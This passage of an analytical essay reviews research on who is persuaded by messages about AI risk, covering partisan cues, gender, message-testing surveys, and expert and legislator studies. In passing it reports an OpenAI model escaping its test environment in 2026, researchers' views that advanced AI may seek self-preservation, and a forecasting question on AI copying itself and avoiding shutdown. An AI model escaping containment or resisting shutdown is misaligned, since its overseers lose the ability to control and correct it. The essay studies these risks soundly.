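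Researchers have run similar studies on other subjects. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which party supported an invented trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it. In *Concede or Resist?*, more than 1,000 local officials reacted to state governments overriding local rules. They objected much more, and were more willing to fight back, when the other party controlled the state. That dispute closely resembles the one over state AI laws, and officials presumably know more about it than voters do. If people respond to AI in the same way, an endorsement from a prominent Democrat could reduce Republican support for a campaign.

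Comparing party supporters in ordinary surveys can't show whether parties change their supporters' minds about AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than supporters of other parties to want AI systems moderated, for example to make them safer or less biased. Leaders of those parties express similar views, and the study suggests that supporters adopt them from the leaders. But people who already cared about bias may have chosen the Democrats or the Greens for that reason.

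Voters may soon hear many more party cues about AI. *How new issues become polarized* attributes legislators' early agreement on AI policy partly to its newness, as there were no settled coalitions or party positions. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* finds that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans favouring a hands-off approach. Republican voters are more supportive of regulation than their representatives, with 77% preferring mandatory safety measures to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's poll. These voters could push their politicians towards regulation, as the penalty for Republican candidates in strongly Republican states suggests, or they could come to share their politicians' hands-off view.

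In a May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring people in his party. The difference could also be because Republicans worry less about their jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI, compared with 50% of employed Democrats.

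In 2021, Castelo and Ward found that conservatives were less comfortable than liberals with self-driving cars and AI diagnosis, and thought this was because conservatives are more sensitive to risk. In the 2026 polls, Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats. The poll questions were about AI in general, so the results are only loosely comparable, but a fixed difference in sensitivity to risk would not easily explain both.

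## Education, gender and age

The claim that women and graduates are easier to persuade about AI risk goes back to an early study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory. Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, in ten surveys of 50. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century, before and after seeing one news article or video about the dangers of AI. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. It rose more among women than men, more among people with a bachelor's degree than people with other levels of education, and more after videos than after articles.

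### How large the differences were

Otto describes women as more influenced than men, "with an average increase of 4.3%". That could mean that women's estimates rose by 4.3 points, or that they rose by 4.3 points more than men's. Only the second reading fits the other numbers. The average rise for everybody was 6.8 points, so if women had gone up by 4.3 and men by less, the overall average would have been below 4.3. The same reasoning applies to the 3.0 points for a bachelor's degree and the 4.8 points for videos. All three must be gaps between groups, and they imply roughly these shifts:

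| Comparison | Gap | Implied rises | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 4.3 points | 9.0 and 4.7 | Half the participants were women |
| Bachelor's degree and other levels | 3.0 points | 8.6 and 5.6 | Two in five had a bachelor's degree |
| Videos and articles | 4.8 points | 10.2 and 5.4 | Three videos and seven articles, as Otto lists |

If these are right, women moved nearly twice as far as men.

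The gender gap has better support than the education gap. Georgiadis looked at five traits: age, gender, education, country and field of work. With five traits, the chance that at least one will pass the 5% significance test by luck is nearly one in four. A common correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by five, which gives 0.01. The gender gap meets that threshold and the education gap apparently doesn't, since Otto gives its p-value only as below 0.05. Otto gives no results for age, country or field of work.

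The education result is also odd, because people with a master's degree or a doctorate shifted their views less than people with a bachelor's. If education made people more receptive, they should have shifted at least as much. Perhaps people with a bachelor's degree can follow the argument but haven't already heard it. But chance explains the result about as well, so it isn't a good reason to aim a campaign at graduates.

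Even the gender gap is imprecise. If the p-value were exactly 0.01, the 4.3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1 point to nearly 8, though a smaller p-value would narrow that range. The gap could also come from a few people. If 250 of the participants were women, 14 or 15 of them jumping from 5% to 80% could account for all of it, with the rest moving no more than the men did.

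### What the missing control group does to the comparison

The study had no control group, so some of the 6.8-point rise may come from demand effects or simply from asking people twice. This is less of a problem for the comparison between men and women:

gap in shifts = (effect on women − effect on men) + (survey artefact in women − survey artefact in men)

Here "survey artefact" means any change that would have happened without a persuasive message. It makes the average change too high, but it distorts the gap between men and women only if it differs between them, as it would if women were more inclined than men to give the answer a researcher seems to want. Georgiadis had no control group to measure that difference.

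The ten surveys may also have had different mixes of people. Suppose 40% of the women and 20% of the men saw a video. Videos did better by 4.8 points, so this imbalance alone would put women about 1 point ahead, which is too little to explain the 4.3-point gap between women and men.

The result about videos is open to objection because all three of the Dutch-language items were newspaper articles, so comparing videos with articles partly means comparing Americans with Dutch people. The videos also differed from the articles in content and length. Readers of Otto's summary noticed that a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning had done especially well, and one attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the video was an interview with the author James Barrat, whom he thought an excellent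 speaker. There were only three videos, so one good speaker could account for much of the difference.

Peter Wildeford warned in the same discussion that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. So Georgiadis's averages may not hold for the general public. The gender gap could still hold, but only if it is about as large among conservatives and people who left school early. The sample probably included few people from either group.

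### Why women might move further

Later research gives a reason to think the gender gap is real. In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and her colleagues asked nearly 3,000 Americans and Canadians whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women's answers averaged 4.87 and men's 4.38, according to NDTV's *Why Women Are More Wary of Artificial Intelligence Than Men*. Women's average was 11% higher, a gap of about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) incorrectly describes this as women being 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits.

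That gap is only a difference in baselines, but the researchers also varied how likely AI was to create jobs. Men and women responded similarly when job gains were guaranteed, while women became significantly more sceptical than men when the gains were uncertain. Gender does seem to be a moderator here, because the same uncertainty had a larger effect on women.

Magistro attributes the difference to women's greater aversion to uncertainty. The survey measured attitudes to risk by offering people a choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000, and women were more averse to risk in general. But a job gain that might not happen is a worse prospect as well as a less certain one, so someone who cares more about unemployment would respond in the same way. Magistro and her colleagues also found that women are more exposed to the potential harms of AI, such as losing a job to it,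 which would be a reason to care more. In the experiment on jobs by Battiston and colleagues, risk aversion made no significant difference to how people responded to the speeches.

A bigger obstacle to applying this to campaigns is that participants in the experiment were told the odds. A campaigner first has to convince people that the odds are bad, and women may be no quicker than men to accept that.

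Another possible explanation is that more women than men are new to the subject. In Magistro's survey, women were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits of AI are. Under the updating model described earlier, people with few considerations in mind should give a new one more weight. If that explains the difference, men and women who have heard equally little should move equally far. However, Georgiadis's participants were nearly all newcomers, judging by the Observatory's question about causes of extinction. Over 90% of those asked didn't mention AI or robots, according to a comment by one of the people involved beneath a copy of *Paper Summary*. If both men and women were mostly new to the idea, familiarity can't easily explain a twofold difference between them.

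### Gender as a guide to who is worried

Much of the discussion of gender and AI risk is about people's baseline views. In Roniger's dissertation, age and gender predicted support for a pause, and Futurion (2026) found women in Sweden more pessimistic about AI than men. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men". The figure comes from Seismic's survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Seismic is a non-profit that uses media campaigns to build public pressure on AI.

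Seismic's "2.2 times more concerned" is hard to interpret because concern has no natural unit. A ratio like this can come from a small group at one end of a scale. If 22% of women and 10% of men chose the most worried answer, women could be called 2.2 times as concerned, even though 78% of women and 90% of men chose a different answer. Seismic's ratio and Magistro's half-point gap could therefore describe similar populations.

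In Clearer Thinking's survey, a statistical model based on demographics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned Americans were about AI. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits with more than negligible predictive power, and both had very modest effects. Using demographics to guess each person's concern would make the typical error only about 4% smaller than guessing the average every time. A campaigner who assumes that a particular woman is worried about AI, or that a particular man isn't, will often be wrong.

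### Ranking 18 messages

A trait that only weakly predicts how much people worry may still predict which worries they respond to. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for Seismic or an agency called Blue State, examined this question, among others, in the MaxDiff study described earlier. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

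One of their questions might have looked like the example below. The message about a therapist is real, and the other three are invented.

| Message | Theme | One person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is taking the jobs people start out in | Jobs | Most compelling |
| A chatbot shouldn't be a child's best friend | Children | |
| AI was a good therapist, "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" | Mental health | |
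| AI could end the human race | Existential risk | Least compelling |

With two clicks, this person has settled five of the six possible comparisons between pairs of messages. The jobs message beats the other three, and the messages about children and the therapist both beat the one about extinction. Only the order of those two middle messages remains unknown. Over 15 questions, a person sees each of the 18 messages about three times on average, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is:

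score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that people saw 3,500 times, and picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, would score 0.2. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all 18 are good.

Messages about jobs scored highest among the six themes, and messages about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that theme seems to depend less on wording.

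Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its style. The mental health results don't fit this conclusion well, because the therapist message lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can change a theme's rank. The existential messages may also have been weak examples of their kind, although a theme that does badly in most groups probably has a problem beyond wording.

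The differences between groups were these:

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Women | More drawn to messages about children |
| People without children | Ranked children second |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Most drawn to jobs and children |
| Aged 35 to 44 | More attentive to mental health |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Most drawn to inequality |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Ranked existential risk fourth of six |
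| Trump voters and the oldest people | Most drawn to weapons of mass destruction |

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among the youngest adults, so the study's abstract overstates the result when it calls the theme the lowest-performing "across all demographics". If the sample resembled the adult population, it included only about 120 of these young adults, so they may not differ from everyone else. They are also not obviously a better audience for warnings about extinction. In the Rethink Priorities survey of people who rejected the extinction statement, younger respondents more often said that other problems mattered more.

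### Whether people respond to what affects them

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking partly by the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with information they can connect to their own lives. Almost everyone has worried about a job or a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They add that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble grasping exponential growth, which would both make warnings of extinction by fast-improving AI less persuasive. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects, not from an experiment on AI.

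Self-reference, the idea that people respond most to threats to themselves, doesn't explain the age results very well. Messages about jobs did best with people over 65, most of whom have retired, rather than with people in the middle of their careers. Messages about children also did well with people who have none. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people of grandparents' age are especially concerned about what AI will do to society. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is consistent with this, since the warning about jobs made over-65s more willing to sign a petition. Older people may be thinking of their children and grandchildren, in which case "self-reference" would have to include threats to family.

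In Seismic's five-country survey, about half of parents said they would be worried if their child became friends with an AI, and about two-thirds if the relationship were romantic. But a campaign about children aimed only at parents would miss people without children and people whose children have grown up, and both groups liked the theme.

In the focus groups that accompanied the research, participants cared deeply about jobs, the top theme, but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The most compelling of the 18 messages may therefore lead readers to retrain rather than take political action, such as signing a petition.

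### Why a popular message may persuade nobody

A MaxDiff score can't show which group is most receptive overall. Suppose a typical woman would rate messages about jobs, children and extinction at 9, 8 and 6 out of 10, and a typical man would rate them at 5, 4 and 2. The woman finds every message more compelling, but both would rank the messages in the same order, so they would give identical answers in a MaxDiff survey. If the results show that women are more drawn to messages about children, this means only that women prefer those messages to the alternatives more than men do. Men could still be more affected by every message on the list.

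A message may also score highly because people already agree with it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. A message about jobs confirms what most of those people already think, which may be why they find it compelling, but it can't make them start worrying about jobs.

Warnings about the danger AI poses to humanity came last in the MaxDiff ranking, but they can still change beliefs. They raised estimates of the likelihood of extinction in Georgiadis's study and ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. These results do not contradict the ranking, because someone can find a warning about extinction less compelling than one about jobs and still conclude that extinction is more likely than they had thought.

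Dillard, Weber and Vail's *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. The paper concludes that such judgements are valuable when designing a campaign. The correlation is fairly strong, and it seems to support researchers who choose the message that people rate highest.

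But this correlation is between people. It means that those who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it promotes. A campaigner choosing between messages needs a different fact, which is whether the message with the higher average rating also produces the larger average shift. The two can come apart, as in this invented example with six people:

| Person | Message | Rating out of 10 | Shift in P(doom) |
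|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs | 9 | +6 points |
| 2 | Jobs | 7 | +4 points |
| 3 | Jobs | 5 | +2 points |
| 4 | Extinction | 8 | +9 points |
| 5 | Extinction | 6 | +7 points |
| 6 | Extinction | 4 | +5 points |

Across the six people, ratings and shifts have a correlation of about 0.5, slightly higher than Dillard and colleagues found. Yet the jobs message has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and the smaller average shift (4 points against 7), so anyone who chose by rating would have picked the message that changed people's views less. The decoy in the AI Impacts poll is a small example of this from a real survey.

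A message about jobs isn't meant to raise P(doom), so judging it by that measure is slightly unfair. If the aim is support for regulation, the jobs message might well do best on both counts. A study could test this by showing each person one theme or none, at random, and then asking everyone the same questions about policy.

Trippenbach and colleagues probably used MaxDiff instead of an experiment with a control group because it costs less. If they had divided their 1,063 respondents among six themes and a control group, each group would have had about 150 people. On a yes-or-no question that split people evenly, a theme would have needed to move opinion by about 11 points to stand out from chance, and few messages about AI do that. MaxDiff gets a clear ranking from the same number of people because everyone compares many messages. It is a cheap way to drop the least-liked messages from a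 long list before testing the rest properly, though it may also drop a persuasive one.

### Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians

Trippenbach and colleagues also try to identify the people who would be easiest to mobilise. They use Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, conducted four months before the message test. Respondents answered 15 questions by placing themselves on a slider between two opposite statements about AI or the world in general.

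The researchers first put the answers through principal component analysis, a method that finds questions people tend to answer alike and combines them into fewer summary scores. This prevents five similar questions from counting five times. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers. Next they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of groups whose members cluster around a typical set of answers:

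p(x) = π₁N₁(x) + π₂N₂(x) + … + π₂₀N₂₀(x)

In this equation, x is a person's set of scores and p(x) is how common that set is in the population. Each π is the share of people in one group, and each N is a bell-shaped distribution of that group's scores. The software starts with a guess about the distributions and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group. It then adjusts the distributions to fit those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

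They chose 20 groups using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × log(n) − 2 × log(L)

L measures how well the model fits, n is the number of people, and k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate. A lower BIC is better. Adding a group always allows a closer fit but also raises k, so it lowers the BIC only if the fit improves enough to outweigh the increase in k.

The researchers put each person in their most probable group. Someone with a 35% chance of belonging to one group and a 33% chance of belonging to another counts fully as a member of the first, so the groups are less distinct than their names make them sound.

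Of the 20, Seismic picked five that combined more concern about AI, or jobs more exposed to it, with a greater tendency to take civic action. Its press release compares them to "tinder-dry" places in a forest. Trippenbach and colleagues then focus on two of the five.

Tech-Positive Urbanites recognise the benefits of AI but worry about their jobs, finances and future. Most have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, feel safer in their own jobs and worry more about society and future generations. They are generally better off, slightly older and socially progressive. They watch traditional television news, vote and sign petitions. They are also the group most likely to say that AI isn't regulated enough (60%).

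Trippenbach and colleagues call these two groups "the easiest to mobilize". That may be true, because people who already sign petitions are good candidates to sign another, and Seismic's strategy of starting with near-term harms depends on signatures. But the groups were chosen for their concern and civic activity, not for having changed their minds. Saying that World Guardians are worried about AI is also partly circular, since worry was one of the reasons for picking them. Most of them already want more regulation, so they may have as little room to change their minds as Group A in the first invented table.

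Single demographic traits can mislead. In the same survey, richer people were more optimistic about AI than poorer people, but the World Guardians group is well-off and among the most concerned. A campaigner going by income alone would avoid the well-off and so miss this group.

Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, makes a stronger claim for this kind of grouping. Using a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, Stone divides the public into six "mindsets" and reports that they predict people's policy views, voting and response to messages better than demographics do. The mindsets are based on what people think about AI, so they ought to predict their other views on AI, including policy, better than age or gender does. Predicting who will change their mind is harder, because people who like a message for the opinions they already hold can have less to learn from it.

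## Researchers, forecasters and officials

AI researchers and elected officials are a tiny share of the population, but researchers build AI systems and officials can regulate them. Researchers seem harder to persuade than officials, perhaps because researchers already have views on the subject and few officials have had time to form any. However, much of the evidence comes from small samples or from campaigners' own counts.

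### What AI researchers think

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

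The answers formed two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

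Field calls these distinct worldviews, but the analysis shows only which statements go together, and doesn't establish that researchers split into two camps. It links statements with a correlation as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, one from each worldview. The two answers are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

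Many of these researchers didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
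| Markov random fields | A specialised statistical model, for comparison | 41% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But worry can also lead people to read about safety. The safety researchers know these terms from their jobs and could account for much of the difference. There were also very few of them, perhaps only seven, a number that fits all their published average answers.

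Field also tested whether reading changes researchers' minds. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse that mentioned neither existential risk nor superhuman AI. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

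The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that experts' worldviews resist change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, the difference between two texts would have to be roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance, depending on how consistently people answer the same question twice. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public by less than 0.3 points on a scale of the same length, so Field would probably have missed a shift of that size among researchers.

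Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant complained about a text's "usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that simply extend a trend line. Advocates can learn from these reactions what annoys researchers, but not which text is best at changing their minds.

### An hour with an interviewer

Long conversations may change more minds than short readings. In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, most of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous and asked whether they seemed valid. The first was that the systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive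 to avoid being shut off or limited.

In Gates (2022), *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, the people who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37) and to have more citations. People who had already heard of AI safety were also slightly more sympathetic. But hardly anyone worried about AI risk without first believing that very general AI, capable of replacing people in every current job, would arrive. The two arguments didn't address researchers' doubts about that. The same doubt was common in Field's later survey, where 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about.

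When Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment themselves, many wanted to know which problems were close to their existing research. Gates concluded that advocates should bring concrete projects instead of general philosophical ideas. According to Field, Gates's interviews also showed that researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

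This is one of the few studies to check on people months after they heard the arguments, and its response rate is very high. But it had no comparison group, and people were answering a yes-or-no question from their interviewer, which makes them more likely to say yes out of politeness. The question also didn't ask which way their views had changed, so someone who had become more sceptical could have truthfully said yes. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates says that being friendly, knowing the arguments and having a position at Stanford probably helped the interviews go well. Those qualities would also make the arguments more persuasive and a polite yes more likely.

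Gates found it hard to predict whom the interviews would affect. Neither sympathy for the arguments nor expectations about when general AI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. Gates saw tentative signs that people new to AI safety were more likely to report one, which would match the pattern at Harvard. The best predictor was whether people said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind (a correlation of 0.49). Both answers are self-reports, so the correlation may partly reflect a tendency to say yes.

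### Forecasters who argued for months

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in a particular threat, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The organisers rewarded both persuasive explanations and accurate forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

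Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, particularly on questions too far in the future for them to be embarrassed by a wrong answer. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimates do suggest a bias, but someone who sincerely thinks the danger is a few decades away would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

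The institute then tried a more intensive format with fewer people. In April and May 2023, it put 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to work together for eight weeks. They read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
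| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 11 specialists |
| Time each person spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
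| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. The debate may have contributed little to even this modest convergence, because many participants said that other things had changed their forecasts. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth answer in order, so one or two people could have produced the change in either group's median.

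The institute considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The first was that people hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other. The institute found moderate evidence against this, since people put in many hours and could summarise the other side's case well. However, a reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that group had put first in its own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

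The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%.

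Some arithmetic helps to explain why even a good crux does so little. If a person's forecasts are consistent, then:

P(doom) = P(finding) × P(doom if finding) + P(no finding) × P(doom if no finding)

A sceptic with a P(doom) of 0.12% might think there is a 10% chance of such a finding. The finding could then raise their P(doom) to at most 1.2% (0.12% ÷ 10%), even if all of the risk lies in the worlds where it happens. That is ten times their original forecast but still far below 20%. To get that high, they would have to see a finding they had considered nearly impossible, or rethink the reasoning behind their original forecast.

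The institute found more support for the third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the long run. Nearly everyone expected powerful AI this century, but the sceptics thought AI would take centuries more to displace people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They gave surprisingly similar estimates for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Someone described as a sceptic about extinction by 2100 may therefore still be quite worried about AI.

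The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader replied that this difference may have nothing to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past.

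Some of the forecasts have since come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Forecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists:

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
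| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This counts against the assumption that AI will change slowly, but it doesn't settle who is right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both expected too much progress in climate technology. People's accuracy had no significant correlation with how much long-term risk they saw.

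The sceptics in the 2023 project said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them more than theory. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything they saw during the eight weeks. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would take little effort.

### Why well-informed people might move so little

The most natural explanation may be that experts have already considered most of the arguments, so hearing another changes their views little. This fits the updating model and the Harvard talk, where none of the ten self-described experts raised their P(doom). It fits the 2023 project less well, because most of the sceptics were generalists. Their 80 hours of reading and debate should have given them plenty of new material, unless they had already covered it in the tournament.

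Another possibility is that experts know better counterarguments. If so, the most accomplished researchers should be the most sceptical, but in Gates's interviews they were the most sympathetic. Good counterarguments can also sway people who are already concerned, though. The concerned group's median fell by five points in a debate with people who were skilled at questioning forecasts.

There is little evidence for the suspicion, popular among campaigners, that people paid to build AI don't want to hear that it is dangerous. Gates found no big difference between industry and academic researchers in sympathy for the arguments, and cites a larger 2022 survey in which people in industry were more worried than academics. In Field's survey, people in industry rejected the claim that safety work wastes time more strongly than academics or even safety researchers did, although the survey included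 only 14 people from industry. Superforecasters, who have no careers in AI to protect, hardly changed their minds either. Safety researchers also have a professional interest, since their jobs depend on the risk being real.

Selection probably explains more of experts' apparent resistance to these arguments than campaigners realise. Suppose an argument convinces 10 of 100 AI researchers, and all ten leave to work on safety. In a later survey, those ten would have little left to be convinced of, and the argument would already have failed with the other 90. Neither group would move, although the argument had once persuaded one researcher in ten. The 2023 project had a similar problem because the institute deliberately chose people who strongly disagreed. Its results show how hard it is to shift people with firm and opposite views, but not how hard it is to shift a typical expert. *Reflections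 on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* suggests that people are similarly stubborn on other subjects. Among scholars who had worked with their opponents on topics other than AI, only about 34% clearly reported that anyone had updated their beliefs.

Researchers could test these explanations by recruiting AI students who haven't yet heard the case for existential risk, showing it to a random half and following both halves for several years. If the students' views changed as much as the public's and the persuaded students then went into safety work, selection would be the better explanation. If their views barely changed even at first, technical knowledge would be a likelier cause.

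### What officials thought to begin with

Politicians are less likely than AI researchers to have settled opinions. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. State legislators may feel much the same. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that a poll answered by 40 Ohio legislators showed confusion over how to regulate AI and who should do it.

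Between the two surveys by Hatz and colleagues, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the share of officials who supported government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose in both parties but much more among Republicans, a majority of whom supported regulation by 2023, though Democrats remained more supportive. The 18-point rise is larger than the effect of any single message on policy opinion in the experiments on AI risk described so far, which suggests that events can move officials more than arguments do. But the surveys had no comparison group and sampled different people each time, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT or which officials changed their minds. The surveys were also about AI in general, and these officials mostly expected surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, not extinction.

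### Stories and facts in a legislator's inbox

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a much larger experiment on politicians. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of every state legislator in the United States, more than 7,300 in all. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either ethics or economic and technological competition.

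Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone clicked on a link, registered for a webinar about AI or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control emails. These increases are relative, so if five offices in 100 had engaged with the control email, 6.4 would have engaged with the expert information and 6.7 with the story. The difference between the two was too small to matter, and the researchers concluded that they worked equally well.

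*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that ethical and economic emails did about equally well, whichever party the legislators belonged to. Party mattered less than whether the legislature was well resourced, with longer sessions and more staff, and whether the state had already passed laws on AI. Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures and in states without such laws. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures that most need information often have the least capacity to take it in.

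The experiment measured attention rather than persuasion, so the second result isn't clear evidence of the newcomer effect. A legislator who clicked on a story about a wrongful arrest may already have had strong views on policing, and some clicks may have come from staff members who were told to keep up with technology. Legislators in states without AI laws may also have had more reason to look for advice. Few legislators were getting emails about AI in 2021, and a similar message would compete with many more now.

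### Briefings and signatures

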